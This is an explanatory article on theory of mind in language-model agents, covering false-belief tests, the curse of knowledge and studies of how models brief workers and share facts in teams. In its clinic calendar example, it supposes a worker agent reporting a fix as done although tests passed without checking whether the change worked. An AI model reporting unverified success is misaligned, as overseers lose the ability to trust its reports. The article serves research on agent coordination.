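# Theory of mind in language-model agents: how well models judge what a partner or worker needs to be told

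## What does it mean for a model to know what another agent knows?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and to use these to predict or explain what they do. For example, a person uses it to guess that a colleague back from holiday has not heard about the new door code, and to mention the code before the colleague needs it. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes and children since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. This matters in practice because these models now work alongside people and other models and often have to decide what to tell them.

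"Know" is a loaded word to use of a program, but it can be defined by behaviour. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a guide for organisations that run several AI systems together, counts a system as "planning" if it produces outputs that people would associate with planning in a human, without claiming that the mechanism is the same. Similarly, a model can be said to know what another agent knows to the extent that its answers and actions change, in the right way, with what the other agent has and has not seen.

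### From a chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas that, for instance, hung too high or lay outside the bars. The trainer then gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

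Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had attributed to the actor a purpose and some knowledge of how to achieve it. But they admitted that the banana problems could not rule out other explanations. She might have been completing a familiar sequence, or choosing what she herself would do in that cage without considering what the actor knew. An animal or program that predicts others' actions from what it would do itself will seem perceptive until it has to predict someone who knows less than it does.

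So the test had to involve two parties who knew different things. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists answered Premack and Woodruff's question with a "no" and set it aside, while researchers on child development took it up. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first well-known result in 1983. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, they showed children aged three to nine a sketch in which someone puts an object away and another person moves it while the first is absent. This is a false-belief test, a story test that asks where someone with outdated information will look for an object.

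*Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) introduced a simpler version that uses two dolls and a marble. Bloom and German (2000) call this version the standard one.

1. The experimenter introduces Sally and Anne and checks that the child can tell which is which.
2. Sally puts her marble in her basket and leaves.
3. While Sally is away, Anne takes the marble and hides it in her own box.
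4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble.
5. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is, and where it was in the beginning.

The right answer to the main question is the basket. The child knows that the marble is in the box, but Sally didn't see it moved, so she should still believe it is in the basket. The last two questions are controls. A child who answers them correctly has followed the story and remembers it, so a wrong answer about Sally must have some other cause.

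Of 27 typically developing preschool children, 23 passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed, though every child in the study answered the control questions correctly. All sixteen pointed to where the marble really was, including the experimenter's pocket when it was moved there in the second trial. They made an egocentric error, treating their own knowledge as if the other party had it too.

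Still, a single answer from a child is weak evidence. Bloom and German stress how much else the task demands: the child must follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember two locations. Passing also shows only that the child made one correct prediction about one doll. Language models have taken many versions of the test, but a model may have read the story and its answer during training.

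### Common ground

Sally and Anne never talk to each other, but people who do need a view of what the other knows and of what they both take for granted. Common ground is what the people in a conversation know and know that they share. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to be there and also believe that they both expect it, or neither has much reason to go.

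Clark distinguishes between personal and communal common ground. Personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have had together, such as this morning's conversation. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group, so two paediatricians who have never met can assume that they share a great deal of medical knowledge. The distinction also applies to models. Two copies of one model have a very large communal common ground because they share everything they learned in training, but if only one of them has spent the morning on a job, they have no common ground about what happened that morning.

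In conversation, people repair gaps in understanding as they go. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes a man who asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She is not sure she heard him, and says "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she answers the question only after this repair of a few words. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. It continues until both people believe that she has understood him "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

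Written messages make that repair slow or impossible. Clark and Brennan list eight features that help people ground what they say, among them seeing each other, hearing each other and receiving words as the other produces them. Letters and email have only two, which let the reader reread and the writer revise. A newspaper reporter gets no feedback while writing and, Clark points out, has to imagine a class of readers and infer what they already share.

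Clark and Brennan quote the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim to be as informative as the purpose requires and no more. They find that it describes conversation poorly, because speakers and listeners try to keep their combined effort low, so people utter half-formed sentences and let the listener help. The maxim still mostly applies to one-way instructions, because a reader who cannot ask questions cannot help in that way.

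### The curse of knowledge

People who know something tend to overestimate how much of it others know, so they tend to explain too little when they write for less informed readers. This bias is called the curse of knowledge. The best-known illustration is a 1990 study by Elizabeth Newton, then a graduate student at Stanford, which Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* recounts. Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a famous song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, predicted that listeners would succeed half the time. Listeners heard only the tapping and named 3 songs out of 120.

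Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, turned the effect into something measurable. Let I₀ be what a less-informed person knows and I₁ what a better-informed person knows, where I₁ contains all of I₀ and more. Let X be a quantity both might estimate, and write E(X | I₀) for the best estimate of X from I₀. The better-informed person's task is to guess the other's estimate. Camerer and colleagues model the guess as

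guess = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

A person with w = 0 correctly sets the extra information aside completely, while a person with w = 1 acts as if everyone knew it. Suppose people without the information would estimate a company's earnings at $3 a share, and the true figure is $4. Someone who knows the true figure and guesses that the others will say $3.50 has a w of one half.

In the experiment, 51 students read reports on eight real companies and predicted each one's 1980 earnings. Other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings included and guessed the first group's average prediction, for money. Their guesses leaned towards the actual earnings. A further 31 students made the same guesses without seeing the actual earnings, and their guesses scattered evenly around the first group's average, so the bias came from the extra knowledge, not from the difficulty of guessing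 what other people think. Telling participants after each round how far off they had been did not reduce the bias. Trading in a market cut it by about half, with less biased participants acting somewhat more often than the rest.

The curse of knowledge may be hard to overcome because learning an answer makes people's own experience a worse guide to how hard the question is. Tullis and Feder (2022) found evidence for this in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*. In their first experiment, 131 participants went through 40 trivia questions three times. Each time they answered, saw the correct answer and estimated what share of novices would know it. As they learned the answers, their estimates got worse, both in overall level and in telling easy questions from hard ones. They did not come to rely more on their own experience, which would have been the obvious explanation.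 That experience had become less informative, because struggling with a question is a clue that it is hard, and people who have learned the answer no longer have that clue.

If Tullis and Feder are right, reminding a writer that the reader knows less does little to correct the bias, and telling the writer what the reader knows works better. Earlier studies they cite found that explicit warnings failed to remove the bias. These findings are about people and don't prove that language models share the bias. Although models learned from human writing, only experiments on models can show which human errors they share.

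### Inferring, acting and gaining

A bystander who watches Anne move the marble may still be in the room when Sally returns. The bystander may work out that Sally will look in the basket (inference) and may then tell her "it's in the box" (action), which may help her find the marble sooner (gain).

Any of these can occur without the next. A bystander can predict Sally's mistake and say nothing. A helpful remark brings no gain if Sally was about to look in the box anyway. Sally can even gain without any inference on the bystander's part, if the bystander tells everyone who enters where every object is. Camerer and colleagues point out that misjudging what others know can also make a market work better, because a seller who knows of a product's hidden defect may lower the price after wrongly assuming that buyers can tell.

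The second ability, functional theory of mind, is adapting one's own behaviour to what another agent knows or wants, as opposed to correctly answering questions about it. The Sally-Anne test does not measure this ability. A team's success at a job is not enough to show it either, because the team may have succeeded for other reasons.

### Lead models, workers and briefs

Reid and colleagues define an AI agent as an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and actions, often to achieve a goal that someone has set. A language model needs other software to do this. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls for and feeds the results back to it.

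A model's context is the text the harness makes available to it while it works. This may include standing instructions, the user's messages, files the model has opened and its own earlier steps. The model's information about a particular job comes only from its context, its training and what its tools return.

Many systems divide a large job among several models. A lead model, which many papers call an "orchestrator", splits the task and gives each part to a worker, often called a "subagent" or "executor". The lead model's written instructions to a worker are the worker's brief. Some systems copy the lead model's whole context to the worker, but usually the worker starts with a fresh context and sees only its brief, any standing instructions and whatever it can look up. It has not seen the conversation in which the user explained what mattered. Reid and colleagues list six ways in which groups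 of agents fail. One is "deficient theory of mind", which means that agents make wrong assumptions about one another's knowledge, goals or behaviour.

The lead model's brief should contain the facts the worker needs to do its part well, except those it already has or can readily get from its training, its standing instructions and its tools.

A model can make two kinds of error in choosing what to tell the worker, and both violate Grice's maxim. It can leave out a fact that belongs in N minus H (omission), or include one that the worker doesn't need or already has (excess).

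The lead model doesn't observe either set directly, so it has to estimate both. In these terms, the curse of knowledge is an estimate of H that drifts towards everything the lead model itself knows. At the extreme, where w would equal 1, the lead model treats every fact it could pass on as one the worker already has, and the brief contains only the request. A lead model that took H to be empty would make the opposite mistake and explain everything, including what a file is.

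### A software bug

A clinic's online calendar shows some appointments an hour late. A lead model has spent the morning on the problem, has learned six facts, and is now assigning a worker to write the fix.

| What the lead model knows | Does the worker need it? | Can the worker find it? | Must it be in the brief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Only appointments made in the old phone app are wrong, because the app ignores summer time | Yes | No, the evidence is in live records that the worker cannot open | Yes |
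| B. The code that displays times is in a file called times.py | Yes | Yes, with one search | No |
| C. The user wants the stored records left alone, because the billing system reads them and already corrects for the error | Yes | No, the user mentioned it in conversation | Yes |
| D. The automatic tests pass even with the fault present, because the test server's clock never changes to summer time | Yes | No, the setting is not in the files | Yes |
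| E. The browser's language settings are not the cause | No, given A | No | No |
| F. The name and telephone number of the patient who first complained | No | No | No |

N is A, B, C and D. The worker can get B itself, so N minus H is A, C and D. A short brief is enough: "Appointments made in the old phone app, but not those made on the website, show an hour late in summer. Correct the display and leave the stored records alone, because the billing system depends on them. The tests pass even with the fault present, so check your work with the clock set to a summer date."

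Without A, the worker knows that some appointments are late but not which ones. It may well shift all of them by an hour, including the appointments made on the website, which were already right. Without C, the natural repair is to correct the stored records. The calendar then looks perfect, but the billing system goes on correcting an error that no longer exists. Without D, the worker makes a change, runs the tests, which pass, and reports success whether or not the change had any effect. In all three cases, the worker may tell the lead model that the job is done.

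C is perhaps the easiest to leave out, because the user's wish has been in the lead model's context all morning and has shaped every plan since, like the tune in the tapper's head.

Of the unnecessary items, B would do no harm. It adds a few words but saves the worker a search, so it may even be worth including by Clark and Brennan's standard of joint effort. E is worse because it could lead the worker to read about language settings. F is worse still because it copies a patient's details to a place where they aren't needed.

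An evaluator could test the lead model on this case at three points. The first is whether it can infer that the worker doesn't know what the user said about the records, which the evaluator can check by asking it. The second is whether it acts on that inference, which only the brief shows. The third is whether the sentence about the billing system changes what the worker does. If the worker would have repaired the display and left the records alone anyway, the lead model was still right to include the sentence, but it would not have affected the result.

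## Can models work out what a partner does not know?

When asked directly, recent language models can usually say what another agent does not know. They are less reliable when they have to account for that ignorance in their own predictions or decisions without being asked. The best models of early 2026 did this well in some short games, but most smaller models did not.

### False-belief stories and small changes to them

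Language models first seemed to pass false-belief tests in early 2023, when Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children. In later tests with stories written for the purpose, its successor GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as six-year-olds do, according to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. Kosinski gave the model the words "She believes that the bag is full of" and measured the probability it gave each continuation. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 99%, which is correct because the label is Sam's only information about the contents.

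In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to theory-of-mind stories, each of which should have changed the answer. One story involves Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, which resembles the Sally-Anne test, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket, even though Mark had moved the cat himself.

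Ullman first reported that the model also got a second question about the transparent bag wrong, but later traced that error to a stray double space in the prompt.

Kosinski argued that people must either credit the models with theory of mind or rethink the tests they give to children. Ullman rejects both options, because a test can be sound for children and still mislead about a machine that may have produced the same answers by other means. If a machine solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 and then fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and nobody should call it 99% good at multiplication. Ullman would therefore give a revealing failure more weight than a high average score.

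But some of these failures may have little to do with reasoning about beliefs. Ullman acknowledges that GPT-3.5 may have misunderstood the scene, and the survey describes a 2025 study in which explicitly stating what the altered details implied removed many of the errors. If a model does not infer that a cat in a glass chest is visible, it will get John's belief wrong however well it reasons about beliefs.

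### Knowing and not using it

A model can also predict its partner correctly and then fail to use the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and distinguish it from "functional" theory of mind, which is using those predictions to decide what to do. They argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind. Testing only prediction is reasonable with people, who normally act on their predictions, but we can't assume that a model does.

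Their simplest demonstration is rock-paper-scissors against a partner who makes the same move, such as rock, for 100 rounds. They measured regret, which is how far a player falls short of the best possible play:

regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) / number of rounds

A win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always answers rock with paper has a regret of 0. One who plays each move a third of the time averages 0 points and has a regret of 1.

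LLaMA-2 70B Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, predicted the partner's next move correctly 92% of the time. Yet its regret was 0.86, little better than random play. It would have been 0.12 if the model had always made the winning reply to its own prediction. When Riemer and colleagues told a later Meta model, LLaMA-3 70B, what the partner was about to do, the model's regret was still 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned by trial and error without that help.

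A model can also act well when its predictions are often wrong. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07, although just 64% of its predictions were right. Its regret rose to 0.91 against a partner whose moves responded to the model's own. All these partners had the information they needed, so the games show a weakness in acting on predictions but provide little evidence of how well models judge what someone doesn't know.

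*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested that judgement with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story does not mention what Mary sees or thinks. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing gives 50% on each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models.

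| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5, from August 2025, almost always recognised that the character lacked a piece of information, yet it predicted the wrong behaviour in more than a third of the stories. GPT-4o called the character's behaviour unreasonable in about 85% of the stories, as if the character had known that information.

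The question about what Mary will do gives firmer evidence. Every main character is unaware, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no", and the right answer to the reasonableness question is always that the behaviour was reasonable. A model that tends to answer "no" would do well on awareness and badly on reasonableness without considering Mary. That tendency would not affect the choice between paying and reporting, yet the larger models other than o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 still scored at least 30 points lower on it than on awareness.

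Gu and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting a model's own answer about Mary's awareness back into the prompt. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on predicting behaviour from 67% to 97% and GPT-4o's from 50% to 83%. Telling the models to think step by step helped much less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at some length that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, but it never considered that the neighbour could not know about the snake.

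So the models often had the relevant fact and failed to bring it up. But all three questions are about a third person, and the model never has to decide whether to warn Mary.

### Telling, asking or saying nothing

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, had models decide whether to tell a partner something. The model is player A in a text game, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a description of a room in which players put objects into containers, move them, leave and return. Then it learns which player will have to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, A may tell a player what is in a container, ask a player about one, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point and passing loses nothing, so a model that tells its teammate everything loses points for doing so.

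Suppose everyone watches C put an orange in the bag, then B leaves, and the orange stays there. B is still right about where the orange is, so A should pass. When Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had to answer at once, it paid to tell B about the orange. When it could write out its reasoning first, it wrote that B had seen the orange go in, and it passed.

Ackerman tested 28 models on 26 kinds of situation, ten times each. Ten people recruited through online groups about AI alignment also played and did well throughout, which suggests the rules were clear. Models from before mid-2025 mostly scored near chance when they had to answer at once. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 chose correctly 98% of the time between a teammate who had missed a change and one who had stayed to see the contents. When both teammates had left the room but only one had an outdated belief, GPT-5.2 stayed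 at 98% and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 60%, possibly because it was following a rough rule to inform anyone who had left the room. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect on all the tasks.

Two further experiments help locate the failure. In one, Ackerman kept the descriptions but only asked models what B believed, without requiring a decision. Six models that had done at least partly well in the game named the right object in 99.7% of false-belief cases. In the other, Ackerman replaced the description with a plain list of what each player knew. The capable models' average score on the choice between outdated and correct beliefs rose from 64% to 97%.

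These models could thus work out what B believed, and they could choose well once they had the list, but they struggled to do both in one step. Writing out the reasoning probably helps because the model then produces its own list. Weaker models seem to have a further problem, because the list did not consistently help most of them even though they understood it.

Longer stories did not reliably lower the scores of models that answered immediately, but extra changes in what a character believed did. For example, scores fell when someone moved an object while a character was out and then moved it back. This counts against the idea that the models made mistakes simply because the text was long.

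The models did worst at noticing their own ignorance. In these situations A has left the room while others have stayed, and A will have to name the contents of the container. Ackerman counts asking B as correct. No model did clearly better than chance without written reasoning. The scoring is open to question, because asking guarantees half a point (one for the answer, minus half for asking), while answering from memory earns a full point if the contents haven't changed. Asking is the better choice only if A thinks a change is more likely than not. But the scoring can't fully explain the poor results, since the same models were right only 62% of the time when Ackerman asked whether they knew for certain what was in the container. A model that doesn't notice when its knowledge may be out of date would pass on outdated information without checking it.

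### Two professions and four words

In Ackerman's game, the model can message its partner with information the partner lacks, but in the Epistemic (A)symmetry Schelling Task from *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026), two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Thomas Schelling's argument that people often coordinate without talking by picking whatever stands out for reasons beyond the payoffs. Such a choice is called a Schelling point. Two friends without phones who lose each other in a railway station might both go to the big clock. The clock is no better a meeting place than platform 4, except that each expects the other to think of it. If one of them doesn't know about the clock, the other should choose somewhere else.

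Each player in the task gets a profession, and both players see four words in random order. One word goes with the first player's profession, one with the second player's, one more loosely with both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. A tailor and a surgeon, for example, see "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". Rocca and colleagues vary who knows whose profession, and the instructions always tell each player what the other knows.

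| Condition | What the tailor knows about the partner | What the surgeon knows about the partner | Right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Is a surgeon | Is a tailor | stitches |
| Asymmetric | Is a surgeon | Nothing | scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | Nothing | Nothing | bicycle |

In the symmetric condition, the tailor could choose "fabric" or try to be helpful and choose "scalpel". But the surgeon has the same two options, so they could easily choose different words. "Stitches" is the only word that suits both professions, and the surgeon can work this out too. A model can also succeed just by looking for a word that goes with both jobs, without reasoning about what its partner knows.

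In the asymmetric condition, the surgeon does not know the partner's profession, and so has no reason to think of sewing or to look for a word the two jobs share. The surgeon knows that the partner has heard about the surgery, and will expect the partner to aim for it. The tailor should realise this and choose "scalpel" instead of "fabric", and the surgeon should choose "scalpel" too.

With zero knowledge, the tailor and the surgeon do not know each other's jobs. "Fabric" stands out to the tailor and "scalpel" to the surgeon only because of their own jobs, so each should look at the list as a stranger would. "Fabric" and "scalpel" both go with "stitches", which leaves "bicycle" as the odd one out.

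A player that always picks its own profession's word makes a purely egocentric error. Two such players fail every symmetric and every zero-knowledge game. In the asymmetric game, the surgeon gets the right word this way, but without considering what the partner knows. The tailor's choice is the real test of whether a player can work out what its partner does not know, because the tailor knows more than the partner. A lead model writing to a worker is in much the same position as the tailor.

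### What the models chose

Rocca and colleagues at Google tested 14 models, ten of them Google's own. The strongest was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twelve were open models that are small by current standards, with between 1 and 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model played 90 games, one for each combination of ten profession pairs, three conditions and three prompts, for a total of 1,260 games. Two players choosing at random would agree on the right word once in 16 games.

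Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right word as both players in nearly every symmetric and asymmetric game, whichever prompt it had. Most of the other models failed to agree, or agreed on the wrong word, in more than half of the symmetric games. In the asymmetric games, most of them succeeded only 20–30% of the time, mainly because the informed player chose its own word or the shared one, failing to allow for what its partner did not know.

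Mutual ignorance was harder still. Most models got 10% to 30% of these games right when the prompt told players to consider each other's knowledge, and almost always failed with the other prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled too. One likely reason is that each player has to ignore the only profession it knows about and has no other point of view to adopt, whereas the tailor in the asymmetric game can aim at a known profession.

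Of the three prompts, one instructed the model to choose straight away, one to reason step by step before choosing, and one to reason step by step about what the other player would do given what each knew. Both kinds of reasoning tended to reduce lucky agreement on the wrong word and sometimes increased agreement on the right one. The overall success rate improved only for the most capable models. When weaker models reasoned about the other player, they often contradicted information in the prompt.

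Reasoning had mixed results in other studies too. van Duijn and colleagues describe a word-guessing game, Decrypto, in which reasoning models did worse than older models that don't reason, and a 2026 comparison in which accuracy on theory-of-mind tests tended to fall as the reasoning grew longer. They also describe a method that did better with shorter reasoning, in which the model lists several guesses about what the other agent believes and weighs them against what that agent does. What a model reasons about seems to matter more than how long it reasons, which fits the result with Mary and the mould, where a reminder of what she knew helped far more than an instruction to think.

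### Where the reasoning went wrong

To find out why pairs failed, Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the written reasoning from games that ended without agreement and mark errors from a predefined list. The list covers misunderstandings of the words and professions, mistakes about who knows what, and mistakes in strategy, such as inventing rules or treating one's own associations as obvious to everyone.

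In asymmetric games, the most common error was misstating or ignoring what the other player knew. Models seldom made this mistake about their own knowledge. One model playing a tailor contradicted the prompt by writing that the surgeon knew its profession, and it chose "fabric". In zero-knowledge games, the most common error was for models to pick their own word as if it would stand out to anyone, and they often also made a mistake about the other player's knowledge. One model playing a tailor assumed the other player was also a tailor.

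Failures in symmetric games more often came from strained associations or invented goals. A player acting as a tailor rejected "scalpel" and "stitches" as too obvious and chose "fabric", reasoning that surgeons work with tissues, which are "biological fabrics". In many other failed games, the player correctly tracked what both players knew but still made the wrong choice. Riemer and colleagues found the same gap between inferring and acting.

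Written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reached its choice. Riemer and colleagues point out that models can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they got to their answers. The judge's markings are also uncertain, because Rocca and colleagues checked them informally and did not measure how often people would agree with them. The pattern of errors is plausible, partly because it fits the words the players chose, but the exact proportions are less reliable.

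### How much the Schelling task can settle

Anyone can check whether two words match, so the success rates don't depend on the judge, but they do depend on the word lists, which Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote. Some of its lead could come from recognising shared or neutral words more easily because it chose them. There are only ten lists, and two of them pair a tailor with a surgeon using nearly the same words. Each model played only ten games for each combination of condition and prompt, so one game shifts a score by ten percentage points. Ten games are enough to distinguish near-perfect play from a 20–30% success rate, but not to rank the weaker models.

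Which word counts as "right" also depends partly on definition. Two players who both chose the first word in alphabetical order would win every game, but Rocca and colleagues would count many of those wins as accidental. In the zero-knowledge game with the tailor and the surgeon, the same rule would produce "bicycle" and look like good reasoning. Nobody has yet given the task to pairs of people, so it is unclear how many would choose the expected words.

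Both players are also copies of one model, so each can do fairly well by predicting what it would choose in the other's place. A different model, or a person, would be harder to predict. Unlike most partners, the players cannot exchange messages. In the treasure game of *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), by contrast, one player knows where the treasure is and the other has to work it out from the first player's signals.

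Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models, the most capable of their time, can handle the task. They base this on one such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they compared mostly with much smaller ones. Gemini is also a reasoning model and ran on its default settings, so it may have reasoned before answering even when the prompt asked for an immediate choice. It is therefore unclear from this comparison whether its advantage comes from a better understanding of other minds, more reasoning or greater general ability.

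Ackerman's results make the conclusion about strong models more credible because they cover models from several companies and a quite different game. In both studies, the best models of early 2026 could act on a partner's ignorance when the situation was short and fully described in the text. Neither study shows that they would notice a partner's ignorance in the middle of a long job, where nobody has written down who saw what.

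No results for later models on the Schelling task seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), in which copies of newer models played simple two-player games without a central coordinator. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well in four types but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, on a scale where 1 is the best joint result. These games test whether the players can settle on compatible choices, and they can do so without working out what the other player has not seen.

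## Do agents working as equals share what the others lack and recognise their goals?

The players in the Schelling task could not exchange messages, but agents on a team usually can. Members who each know something different could then pool their knowledge by talking. Most groups of models that researchers tested up to August 2026 did this badly, and agents with conflicting instructions tended to mistake one another for saboteurs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, did far better on both counts, but it is less clear whether it did so by thinking about the other agents' minds.

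### The hidden-profile task

In a hidden-profile task, group members share some facts, and each also has facts that no one else has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, but the unshared facts point to the right one when combined. Stasser and Titus devised the task in 1985 to study human groups. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapted it for language models. In one version, four agents choose between three places of refuge.

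| Option | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and its hotels have supplies ready | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and it offers shelter and volunteers | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck |
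| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails and the school lacks privacy | Nothing |

Judging by the shared facts alone, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But the facts about the river and the dam, combined, mean the bridge will soon flood, and those about the truck and the fire, combined, suggest the tunnel is impassable. The driveway to North Hill is then the only option left.

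Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. If Agent 1 makes the egocentric error of assuming that everyone has read about the river, it has no reason to mention the river. Even if it suspects that the others haven't read about it, a high river doesn't seem important until someone mentions the dam. The agents therefore have to volunteer facts that look minor, or ask each other for them.

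Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. People's choices were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. The model did better than people when given all the facts, but discussion closed less than a third of the gap between its score before discussion and its score with all the facts, compared with more than half for people.

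HiddenBench, the full set of 65 tasks, produced similar results for 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67%, and GPT-5 Nano did not improve with discussion.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a version with only two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. Four copies of a Claude model talked and then voted, 400 times per model. In groups of Mythos 5, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time. For the other models the figure was 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random guessing would be right half the time, so most of these groups would have done better without the facts they all shared.

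Anthropic says performance on the task rises with model intelligence, but one model scored far ahead of a cluster of others, which looks more like a jump. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Later models have improved on HiddenBench too. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 67% for Qwen3.8-27B and 71% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

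### Keeping quiet and giving in

A group can fail to account for the flood because Agent 2 never mentions the dam, or because Agent 2 mentions it once but votes with the others after they keep praising the hotels in West City.

Agent 2 has to suspect that the others don't have the fact before it can volunteer it. To press the fact, it has to notice that the others have heard it but not taken it into account. It also has to see that their agreement is weak evidence, because three colleagues who favour West City because of the same hotels have given it only one reason. People struggle with this too. According to a 2012 meta-analysis that *Consilience* (2026) summarises, human groups discuss what everyone knows far more than what only one member knows.

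The final vote does not show which of the two failures occurred, so Li and colleagues changed the discussion in 18 of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 17 |
| An extra agent sums up each round | 24 | 71 |
| Every agent must state all its facts in the first round | 93 | 98 |

Forcing the agents to disclose their facts almost eliminated the problem. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents can combine facts well but fail to share them. That conclusion fits GPT-4.1 but is less convincing for Gemini.

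The extra agent could only sum up what others had already said, yet it raised Gemini's score by 54 points. Either the agents had mentioned many facts and then overlooked them, or the summaries prompted them to share more. Forced disclosure also reveals every fact before a consensus can form, which removes much of the agents' need to press one another. The scores for ordinary discussion are also oddly low, with GPT-4.1 averaging 32% across all the four-agent tasks, so the exact size of the gains is doubtful.

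Asking agents to share information helped less than forcing them to. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised their score from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Longer discussions did not reliably raise the score, which was 11% after five rounds, 23% after fifteen and 13% after twenty. Telling one agent in four to argue against the others doubled GPT-4.1's score but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Dissent seems to help a group that agrees too early but disrupt one that is already working well.

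A simple routine helped much more. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summed up the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 went from 4% to 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17% to 73%, although nobody had told the agents that their facts differed. A group can improve a great deal without any member working out what the others lack.

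Ruan and colleagues tried the more direct approach of telling agents to consider what the others might know, lack or believe. This raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on HiddenBench from 67% to 75% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 71% to 79%. But the prompt also told the agents to ask targeted questions and share evidence, which may account for the gain.

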